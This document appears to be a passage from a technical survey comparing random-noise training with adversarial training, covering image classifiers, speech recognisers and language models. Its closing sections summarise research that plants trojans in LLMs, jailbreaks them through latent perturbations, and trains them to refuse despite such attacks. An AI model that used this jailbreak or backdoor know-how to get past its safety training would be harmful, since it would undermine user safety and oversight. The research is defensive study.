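In one example, class 1 occupies two intervals on a line, with a narrow strip of class 0 between them and more of class 0 outside. All the data fall in the two intervals and the strip. If the smoothing noise is wide enough, most noisy copies of points in the intervals land in class 0, so the vote misclassifies both intervals. Noise training blurs the labels, so the network assigns the strip to class 1. The added width is enough for class 1 to win the vote, and only the strip is then misclassified. Noise training no longer helps if the strip is wider than the largest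 shift in the training noise.

Pal and Sulam call the distance between separate regions of one class the interference distance. When this distance is large, noise training can only do harm, because it shrinks each region of the class and smoothing then shrinks the region further. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always improved the clean accuracy of the vote, which suggests that real images behave more like the case with a narrow strip. Because the theory assumes an ideal classifier, it also leaves out a simpler benefit of noise training. A real network trained on clean images often fails on noisy ones just because they are unfamiliar.

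Pal and Sulam found that the best noise level for training often differs from the level used for smoothing, but Cohen and colleagues found that using different levels lowered certified accuracy, and that too little training noise did more harm than too much. The two findings are compatible because the correct class only has to win the vote for clean accuracy, but needs a large majority for certified accuracy at a large radius.

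### Removing the noise before classification

Another approach is to denoise each noisy copy before classifying it, so that the classifier needs no noise training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing Gaussian noise. The method still requires training on noise, but for the denoiser instead of the classifier.

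A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many numbered levels, called timesteps. At timestep t, its input is the clean image multiplied by √αₜ plus noise with variance 1 − αₜ. To use the model with noise level σ, Carlini and colleagues find the timestep at which

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.

They multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ, compute the model's best estimate of the clean image, and pass that estimate to an ordinary classifier. A single denoising step gave higher accuracy than the usual long sequence of steps. They suggest that the extra steps add new noise and can only destroy information about the original image.

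The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for the three main approaches.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues) | Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 71.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20% | 13.1% |

Denoising helps most at small radii, where it also gives much higher clean accuracy. The classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 82.8%. At radius 3.0, denoising does little better than the noise-trained network from 2019. One plausible reason is that heavy noise removes detail that the denoiser has to fill in, and errors in that detail can cause the classifier to give the wrong label.

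The comparison also favours diffusion denoising because it uses larger models and more training data. On CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues also tried extra data, the two methods are close. Diffusion denoising with a fine-tuned classifier reached 79.3% at radius 0.25, 65.5% at radius 0.5 and 35.5% at radius 1.0. Salman and colleagues' best results with extra data were 81%, 63% and 40% at the same radii.

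A classifier trained on clean photographs may also do worse on a denoiser's imperfect reconstructions, because they differ from the images it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch, which is known as covariate shift. In its MNIST tests with σ = 0.25, a pretrained diffusion denoiser gave 90.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.75, compared with 96.0% for consistency training. Specialised training can still beat a general denoiser on a simple dataset.

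### Why the average certified radius can mislead

Many papers rank methods by the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the ACR, because a very large majority on an easy image raises it far more than a correct answer on a hard one.

With σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising pA from 0 to 0.76 on a previously misclassified image adds the same amount to the average. A classifier that always returns the same class is an extreme case. Its pA is exactly 1, so its certified radius and ACR grow without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

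On a dataset with two equally common classes, Sun and colleagues compare this useless classifier with one that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every image right. The useless classifier's ACR is higher with 50 copies per image (0.565 compared with 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 compared with 0.756), and higher again with 200.

To test whether the measure had distorted research, they modified noise training to concentrate on easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and used an attack to find harmful noise vectors of the same length as the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the modified training produced a higher ACR than every earlier method they tested. At σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.56 with ordinary noise training to 0.76, while clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

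This method, like the earlier ones, did improve certified accuracy at large radii. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 9.4% to 29.0%. But a single average hides the losses on hard images. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of pA over the test images.

### Choosing the noise for each image

The conflict between small and large radii comes partly from using one σ for every image. Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so the σ that gives the largest radius varies a good deal between images. But a classifier cannot simply pick the best σ for each input, because an attacker could change the image so that the classifier picks a different σ. The proof would then no longer apply, because it compares two votes that use the same σ.

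In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) solve this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. A first network chooses the noise level by a vote, and this choice cannot change within a certified radius. A second network then classifies the image by a vote at that noise level, with its own certified radius. The final guarantee covers the smaller of the two radii, and the chance that it is wrong is at most the sum of the error chances for the two votes. To train the first network, they label each training image with whichever of several tested noise levels gives the largest radius.

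On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher at radius 0.5, 20.0% higher at radius 0.75 and 15.7% higher at radius 1.0 than with earlier methods that vary the noise. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

Even with these improvements, randomized smoothing can certify robustness only against small attacks, and doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

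### The cost of a certified answer

Training with noise adds little computation, but certification is slow. On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, whereas an ordinary network classifies an image in a single forward pass.

Predicting a class by vote, without certifying a radius, takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain, even within the certified radius, by reducing the majority to just over half, because a limited number of copies is then often too few to identify the winning class.

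Diffusion models add to the computation needed for certification. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies would take about two minutes. Their ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds per copy, so the 10,000 copies they used for each certificate would take about four hours on a single processor. Choosing σ for each image takes roughly 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

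### Limits for ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an ℓ2 distance, while many attacks are bounded in ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε on an image with n coordinates can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n. A certified ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ radius of r/√n.

Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2% at 1/255, with 54.6% clean accuracy. Both results improved on earlier ℓ∞ certificates, but the radii are far below the usual 8/255.

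On CIFAR-10, proving robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 through an ℓ2 guarantee requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even with extra data, Salman and colleagues certified only about 25% of images at 1.75. Zhang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, though without a proof. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, the same ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that with 100,000 noisy copies of an image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values.

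Higher resolution does not necessarily reduce the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that doubling an image's height and width lets a classifier average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The classifier can then tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius, but √n also doubles, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This argument requires the extra pixels to repeat information already in the image. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives an example where the largest certified ℓ2 radius shrinks as the dimension grows. If a class occupies only a limited region around an image, noise of length σ√n moves most noisy copies outside that region unless σ is small.

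A better formula based on the same vote shares could not remove the limit on ℓ∞ certification. An ℓ∞ bound of ε allows every change inside a cube around the image, whose corners are at ℓ2 distance ε√n from the image. By Cohen and colleagues' second theorem, if a corner lies beyond R, some base network with the same pA and pB has a different majority prediction under noise at that corner. Certifying the whole cube would therefore require a different kind of noise or more information about the network.

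## Experiments that combine random noise with attacks

Researchers have combined noise with attacks by training a smoothed classifier on attacked noisy images and by training on a learned noise distribution. They have also tried combinations for ordinary networks, which classify an image in one forward pass without a vote. Some use a training target between the average loss and the worst loss, which lets the network fail on rare harmful perturbations and keep more of its clean accuracy. Others keep the worst loss as the target and add noise so that training with a fast one-step attack works.

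### Training on the worst share of random perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an image as a failure only if the network misclassifies more than a share ρ of its random perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, for example, the network has to be right on at least 99% of them. The matching target for a loss is the smallest value that no more than a share ρ of the perturbations exceed. This is difficult to minimise directly, so they minimise an upper bound from finance, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ:

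CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(ℓ − α, 0)] / ρ },

where ℓ is the loss on a random perturbation and α is a threshold that separates the worst losses from the rest.

Suppose ten noisy copies of an image have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.0. Noise training minimises their average, which is 0.70, and the largest loss is 3.0. For ρ = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, 2.4. The formula gives the same value. If the threshold α is 1, the two largest losses exceed it by 0.8 and 2.0, so the average excess over all ten copies is 0.28, and 1 + 0.28/0.2 = 2.4. Any α between 0.6 and 1.8 gives this minimum.

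The example also shows how much the substitute differs from the original target. At ρ = 0.2, the original target is 0.6, because only two of the ten losses are larger. This target leaves out the two worst copies, which are the only ones CVaR training uses.

Robey and colleagues draw 20 perturbations of each image, uniformly within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They adjust a loss threshold α by gradient steps, then update the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds α. The method does not need the gradient with respect to the pixels.

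They also explain why tolerating a few errors should cost so little clean accuracy. Their model has two Gaussian classes in n dimensions and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. To withstand every perturbation, a linear classifier needs each image to be at least ε from the boundary. To withstand a share 1 − ρ of them, the distance only has to be about

εΦ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n.

With 3,072 coordinates, that is 0.042ε for ρ = 0.01 and only 0.086ε for ρ = 0.000001. The loss of clean accuracy therefore disappears as n grows, for any fixed ρ above zero. But a classifier that only just meets this requirement has errors very close to its images, so by the same calculation, it should have almost no protection against attacks.

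### Two tests of CVaR training

Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. Their CVaR-trained ResNet-18 had 93.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.4% for standard training and 84.4% for PGD training. For 88.6% of test images, it classified at least 99% of perturbations correctly, nearly six points more than the best adversarial method they tried. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 0.7%.

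Zhang and colleagues tested CVaR training again for PRBench and got a very different network, with 89.9% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 41.8% under 10 steps of PGD and 33.5% under 20 steps, but 0% under AutoAttack. It also scored 0% under an attack that uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, so the PGD figures probably reflect gradient masking.

The two groups may have used different values of ρ. Robey and colleagues found that a smaller ρ lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD, and the PRBench network differs from theirs in the same way. They chose ρ by trying values from 0.01 to 4, and were surprised that larger values tended to give more robustness to random perturbations. They suggest that training may be unstable when ρ is small. At ρ = 1, however, CVaR is the average loss, and values above 1 do not single out the worst perturbations either. The performance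 of their best networks may therefore depend less on training against the worst perturbations than the method's description suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they scored the method. The original code counted images that the network misclassifies when clean, and they left these out. Dividing the original scores by clean accuracy approximates this change, and CVaR training then falls behind PGD training (94.4% compared with 97.6%). The original scoring is a reasonable measure of how many of all images the network handles reliably, although Zhang and colleagues call it a potential inconsistency. Their version, like their measure of probabilistic robustness, favours methods with low clean accuracy.

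For both studies, the table uses the original scoring, which is the share of all test images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly under at least 99% of uniform random perturbations within 8/255. The PRBench figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the published score by clean accuracy.

| Training (CIFAR-10) | Robey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
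| Standard | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise, one copy per image | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| CVaR, 20 copies per image | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |

The original study and PRBench report almost identical results for PGD training but different results for noise training. In the original study, noise training was no better than standard training, which made CVaR training look like a large advance. In PRBench, noise training did slightly better than CVaR training did in the original study. It also beat PRBench's own CVaR network on clean accuracy and on probabilistic robustness at every noise scale. At scale 0.12, for example, its probabilistic robustness was 70.5%, compared with 68.3% for the CVaR network.

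CVaR training perturbs inputs only with random noise, so comparing it with noise training isolates the effect of concentrating on the worst perturbations. The original study reports a gain of more than nine points from doing this, while PRBench finds a loss. Since PRBench's noise training matches the best CVaR result from either study, there is little reason to use the extra samples that CVaR training needs. Robey and colleagues had presented CVaR training as requiring much less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for noise training.

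### Looking for the widest region of errors

AT-PR, a method from 2025 by several of the researchers behind PRBench, starts from attacks instead of random samples. PGD normally looks for the point with the highest loss, which may lie in a region of errors so thin that random noise almost never enters it. AT-PR looks for errors that noise is more likely to reach:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to get a set of candidate attacks. PRBench used five.
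2. Around each successful attack, explore the decision boundary to find the largest radius within which every point is an error.
3. Train on the attack with the largest such radius.

Removing a wide region of errors should reduce the chance of an error under noise more than removing a thin one. However, the errors nearest to an image may be in the thin regions, so the model may lose some accuracy under attack.

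Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in PRBench. The third row of the table shows KL-PGD, their diagnostic variant of PGD training.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Robustness to uniform noise, scale 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 94.9% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 95.5% | 160 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 94.7% | 27 |

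Compared with PGD training, AT-PR was 2.5 points more accurate on clean images and 2.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Multiplying its probabilistic robustness by its clean accuracy gives about 82.4% accuracy on all noisy images, three points more than PGD training. But KL-PGD reaches about 82.9% by the same calculation, does better on clean and attacked images, and trains in a sixth of the time. AT-PR's search for wide regions therefore has no clear advantage over a simple change to the attack's loss.

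Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), who developed a competing method, did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy in a later comparison. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, they reported 80.3% clean accuracy for AT-PR and 82.0% for PGD training on the same dataset and architecture. AT-PR's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was also lower, at 40.6% compared with 45.8%.

AT-PR trains on attacked images without adding random noise, so its results don't show how useful noise is as training data. PRBench also has no version that keeps the five attacks but chooses among them at random. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the width of the region matters or whether making several attempts at an attack would help by itself.

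### Probabilistic adversarial training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir aim for the same kind of robustness but begin with a mathematical bound. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss under noise must therefore be at least 0.69 times the probability of an error. Rearranged, this gives

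probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise)/0.69.

For example, an average loss of 0.069 guarantees that noise causes an error at most 10% of the time. Their own theorem states the bound in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but its variable part reduces to the average loss. Taken literally, the bound supports noise training.

The link with attacks comes from how they estimate that average. Random draws seldom land on harmful perturbations, so they sample altered images x′ with a density proportional to

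exp(−c₁‖x′ − x‖²) · exp(c₂ℓ(x′)).

The first factor is Gaussian noise around the image x, and the second makes images with a high loss more likely. To correct for choosing high-loss images too often, the method multiplies each image's contribution by a weight proportional to exp(−c₂ℓ). With many altered versions of one image, the correction is exact and the method estimates the gradient of ordinary noise training. If the weights are all equal instead, the method is a form of adversarial training, so changing the exponent in the weights moves it between the two.

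In practice, the method is almost pure adversarial training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir create only one altered version of each image and compare weights across a batch of different images. With the full exponent, c₂ = 0.42, an image with a loss of 5 would get only 12% of the weight of an image with zero loss, and the network would learn mainly from easy images. They therefore reduce the exponent to 0.001, which raises the figure to 99.5%. At this setting, the weights, which they describe as a penalty on extreme attacks, penalize those attacks very little.

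The sampling is also less random than the theory assumes. It starts from a completely random image and takes 100 gradient steps that raise the loss while pulling the image back towards the original. Before each step, it adds a little Gaussian noise, as in Langevin dynamics. With the paper's step size of 0.3, standard Langevin dynamics would need noise with a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, at each step to sample from the stated density. The paper uses 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The procedure is therefore close to an ordinary gradient attack with a random start, except that it penalizes distance from the original instead of limiting it to a fixed radius.

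The method did improve robustness to heavy noise. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including versions with and without the weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| PGD with weights | 81.8% | 45.8% | 76.0% |
| Langevin attack without weights | 83.0% | 32.2% | 79.8% |
| Langevin attack with weights (full method) | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

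The full method gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training but lost 13.3 points of accuracy under PGD attack. At scale 0.1, the gain was only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain at scale 0.2 was larger, from 46.9% to 59.8%, but TRADES reached 56.2% with the same clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was 26.7%, compared with 17.5% for the full method.

Part of the loss under attack may come from the difference in norm between training and testing. The Langevin attack penalises Euclidean distance, while the PGD test limits the change to each pixel. A network trained against the same kind of change as the test has an advantage, regardless of any effect of noise.

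On CIFAR-10, 2.8 of the 3.6 points of improvement appear without the weights. Adding the weights to PGD training lowered the score by a point on this network and raised it by 3.2 points on a wider network trained on CIFAR-100. The weights differ by only half a percent, so chance differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation for both changes. One result supports this explanation. When Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir added the weights to one-step FGSM training of the wider network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 42.6%, but in their three other FGSM comparisons it stayed at about zero. FGSM training is prone to sudden collapse, and the wider network may have collapsed only in the run without the weights.

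The experiments don't include a version of the method with only the added noise removed, so the noise's contribution is unknown, though it is probably small at such a low level. They also don't compare the method with Gaussian noise training, which the bound supports most directly. The method requires substantial computation. It uses 100 attack steps per batch instead of ten, and each epoch takes about seven minutes on one processor, or nearly 12 hours for the full 100 epochs.

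### Why one-step adversarial training collapses

The evidence is clearer that noise helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, the collapse of FGSM training. FGSM takes a single step based on the slope of the loss at one point, which finds nearly the worst point within the radius if the loss is close to linear there. If the loss curves, the step can land on a harmless point and miss much worse ones.

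Training can make this problem worse. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust to attacks in general, or by curving the loss surface so that the single step no longer finds a harmful point. In the second case, accuracy on FGSM examples stays high while accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, often late in training.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier remedies. The first, used by Wong and Rice, starts the attack from a random point. It works at a radius of 8/255 but fails above about 10/255 or 11/255. The second, gradient alignment, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a noisy copy. It works at 16/255, but training takes three to four times as long as with a random start because it requires differentiating the gradient itself.

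Niu and colleagues simplified gradient alignment step by step to find out which part prevented the collapse. They first attacked both the clean image and its noisy copy, and penalised differences between the network's logits instead of its gradients. This halved the training time and worked slightly better. They then dropped the penalty and trained on a mixture of attacked clean and attacked noisy images. The network collapsed less as the noisy images' share of the loss increased. Training on attacked noisy images alone gave results comparable to those with the penalty.

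The method that remained, NoiseAug, adds one line to the original FGSM training:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take one FGSM step, limited to the attack radius.
3. Train on the result with the original label.

With a random start, the noise is part of the attack, so the radius limits the noise and the step together. NoiseAug instead treats the noisy image as the new original, so the attack can use the whole radius on top of the noise. The noise can also be larger than the radius, and Niu and colleagues found that choosing a suitable noise size was critical.

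### What the added noise contributes

Niu and colleagues compared noise with three common ways of varying training images. Cutout hides a square of the image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at a radius of 16/255 and tested it at the same radius using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Added to FGSM training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
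|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.4% | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cutout | 58.1% | 72.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixup | 61.4% | 86.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CutMix | 70.8% | 72.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 59.2% | 36.4% | 29.4% | 21.2% |

Without noise, the network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a clear sign that it had adapted to the one attack it trained on. Adding noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 21.2%. None of the other image changes helped, so the benefit doesn't come merely from more varied training images.

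The first and last rows differ only in the noise, so comparing them gives the clearest measurement of what noise adds to adversarial training. The noise keeps the one-step attack effective enough for the network to learn from it. The noise does not provide the robustness directly, since noise training without attacks scored 0% under AutoAttack in PRBench, even at half this radius.

Niu and colleagues attribute the effect to a more nearly linear loss around each image. This fits the Taylor expansion of the noise objective, in which averaging the loss over small noise penalises curvature. The noise makes it harder for a network to defeat FGSM by curving its loss around one exact starting point, because it would have to defeat the attack from many nearby points too. But the noise and the step together can move an image further than the attack radius allows. Training on these larger changes could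 account for some of the added robustness, and the comparison in the table does not separate their effect from that of a more linear loss.

Clean accuracy was 15 points lower with noise, but the network trained without noise had no real robustness. At the usual radius of 8/255, NoiseAug reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 48.2% under the same PGD test. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench had 83.8% clean accuracy and 49.5% under a weaker 20-step attack. The training recipes differ, but NoiseAug appears to come close to the results of ten-step PGD training with only one attack step.

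Adding a random start to NoiseAug made the networks less robust:

| Attack radius | Start of the attack | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Noisy image | 80.5% | 48.2% |
| 8/255 | Random point around the noisy image | 82.4% | 46.4% |
| 16/255 | Noisy image | 59.2% | 29.4% |
| 16/255 | Random point around the noisy image | 66.3% | 25.8% |

A likely reason is that the random start weakens the attack. Niu and colleagues use a step of 1.25 times the radius, then cut the total change back to the radius. When the attack starts from the noisy image itself, every pixel value moves by the full radius unless its slope is exactly zero. When it starts from a uniformly random point within the radius, some values begin too far in the opposite direction for the step to bring them to the limit, so the average movement is about 86% of the radius. The network therefore trains on weaker attacks,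 which leaves it more accurate on clean images and less accurate under PGD.

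## Evidence from speech recognition and language models

Almost all the evidence on noise training and adversarial training comes from image classifiers. A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so both methods apply to speech with little change. They are harder to apply to text, because nobody can add a small random number to a word.

### Speech recognition

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four kinds of speech recogniser on 100 hours of read English. They trained each one in three ways: on unaltered recordings, on recordings sped up or slowed down by 5%, and on recordings with speed changes, background noise and echo. The noise came from 843 recordings of music, speech and other sounds, mixed in at random volumes, so it differs from the independent Gaussian noise used in the image studies.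 Because noise and echo were added together, their benefits are hard to separate.

Pizzi and colleagues used an attack that Carlini and Wagner developed for speech, making 300 attempts on each trained model with up to 3,000 steps per attempt. The attack has full access to the recogniser and searches for a quiet change to the recording that makes the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. In the table, the word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

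| Recogniser | Word error rate in noise, unaltered training | Word error rate in noise, all changes | Attack success, unaltered training | Attack success, speed changes | Attack success, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5% | 11.5% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1% | 14.4% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
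| Transformer | 19.9% | 18.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first sequence-to-sequence model became clearly harder to attack. The attack success rate on the second fell from 98.3% to 96.0%, a difference of seven attempts out of 300, which could be chance. A failed attack means only that the recogniser didn't output exactly what the attacker wanted, and it may still have got the sentence wrong.

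After training with noise and echo, attacks on both sequence-to-sequence models had to be louder. Relative to the speech, the peak of the perturbation rose by 3.3 decibels for the first model and 4.3 for the second, or about 46% and 65% in amplitude. This resembles Carlini and Wagner's result on images, where attacks needed larger perturbations after noise training but still succeeded.

For wav2vec, which starts from a network already trained on a large amount of speech, adding noise and echo barely changed the loudness of the attack. Speed changes alone nearly doubled the attack's amplitude. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain some of the gains. They recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training. This seems reasonable given the lower error rates in noise, but noise augmentation is weak protection against this attack.

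*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) uses true Gaussian noise, with σ of 0.01 and 0.02. Its defence combines noise training with randomized smoothing, using a vote among transcripts. The combination withstood nearly inaudible PGD attacks, but this doesn't show how much noise training would achieve without the vote.

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial training alone in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. They added FGSM examples to the training data and found that the recogniser coped better with ordinary noise and changes of microphone. Combining this with a method in which one network learns from another's outputs cut the word error rate on one benchmark by a relative 23%.

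Adversarial training can also protect speech recognisers against attacks, but it can reduce their accuracy. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), adversarial training of a small recogniser cut one attack's successes from ten out of ten attempts to one, but raised the word error rate from 10.7% to 31.5%. The recogniser had only five hours of training data, so a larger system might lose less accuracy.

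No published study appears to have compared training with random noise and adversarial training on the same speech recogniser. The existing results are compatible with the findings on images, but they don't show which method works better.

### Where to perturb a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. Adding 0.1 to that number would be meaningless, and adding 1 would pick an unrelated token. There is also no gradient to follow from one token to another.

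A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Later layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called hidden or latent activations. Embeddings and activations can both be changed by small amounts and have gradients, so researchers usually perturb one or the other instead of the text, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains.

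These perturbations to a model's activations only approximate real attacks. A chatbot user can choose words but can't adjust the activations directly, and many perturbed activations correspond to no possible text. Training against these perturbations could defend the model against changes that no user can make, or leave it vulnerable to a prompt that moves the activations much further than the training allowed.

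### Direct comparisons of random and worst-case perturbations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared three ways of training the same models:

- random perturbations of the activations at one layer;
- latent adversarial training, which uses PGD to find the most harmful perturbation at that layer;
- ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the pixels of an image or the embeddings of a text.

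The random perturbations had the same norm as the latent attacks. Before the comparison, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans (hidden triggers that cause a chosen misbehaviour) in each model. They then tested the models' ordinary performance, their resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and whether the trojans still worked.

On ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave the best robustness at every level of clean accuracy. Its advantage was smaller on a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. It did best there when a model had to balance ordinary performance with robustness, but not in every case. Its improvement on a summary measure of that balance was only about 1% greater than that of embedding attacks.

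The third test used Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. Training with latent attacks removed trojans better than training with embedding attacks on one dataset, but worse on another. With some settings, all three methods, including random perturbations, made a trojan stronger.

Matching the norms probably put random perturbations at a disadvantage, because useful training noise in the image studies was many times larger than the attacks. Casper and colleagues tried several sizes for each method, but sizes that suit attacks may be too small for noise. They also didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it has learned to refuse.

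Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared random and gradient-based perturbations at test time. The researchers perturbed one layer of a model while it responded to 100 harmful requests and counted how often it gave a harmful answer. The next table gives the attack success rate at each model's most vulnerable layer.

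| Model | Random | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 41% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 69% | 64% |

Following the gradient at most doubled the success rate, a far smaller advantage than the theory for small perturbations suggests. This is probably because the perturbations were large. Gu and colleagues describe them as small, but their scaling rule makes each one as long as the activation vector it disturbs, and random noise of that size can do a lot of damage on its own.

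Gu and colleagues also trained models with random perturbations at the most vulnerable layers. They call this Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, although it is closer to noise training. The models became more robust to new cases from the same collection of perturbations and kept their general abilities. This is evidence that training on latent noise helps against latent noise, but they did not compare these models with an adversarially trained one.

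### Latent adversarial training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested robustness to jailbreaks. In their targeted method, they used PGD to search, for each harmful request, for a change to the activations that would make the model comply, then trained the model to refuse despite that change. They perturbed four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and changed only the activations for the user's prompt.

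For Llama-3-8B, they compared this with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer harmless answers without perturbing it. The adversarial version also included embedding attacks. The averages below are over six kinds of attack. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Training (Llama-3-8B) | MMLU | Average attack success | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 19.6% | 48.8% |
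| Refusal training | 63.9% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Training with the attacks reduced the average attack success rate by more than two thirds compared with refusal training, and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training. Adversarial training on actual text attacks, which Sheshadri and colleagues tried on Llama-2, took over 700 times as much computation as training with the attacks above.

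The exact attack success rates depend on which automatic grader judges the answers. A second grader counted many more attacks as successful, though the comparison between methods was similar under both graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also wrote prompts by hand that still succeeded against the trained models.

The experiment also included untargeted attacks, which push the model away from refusing without pushing it towards a harmful answer. Training against these protected about as well as training against targeted attacks for some jailbreaks, and much less well for others, so the choice of direction matters. But the experiment had no random perturbations as a control, so refusal training with well-tuned random noise might still achieve part of the gain.

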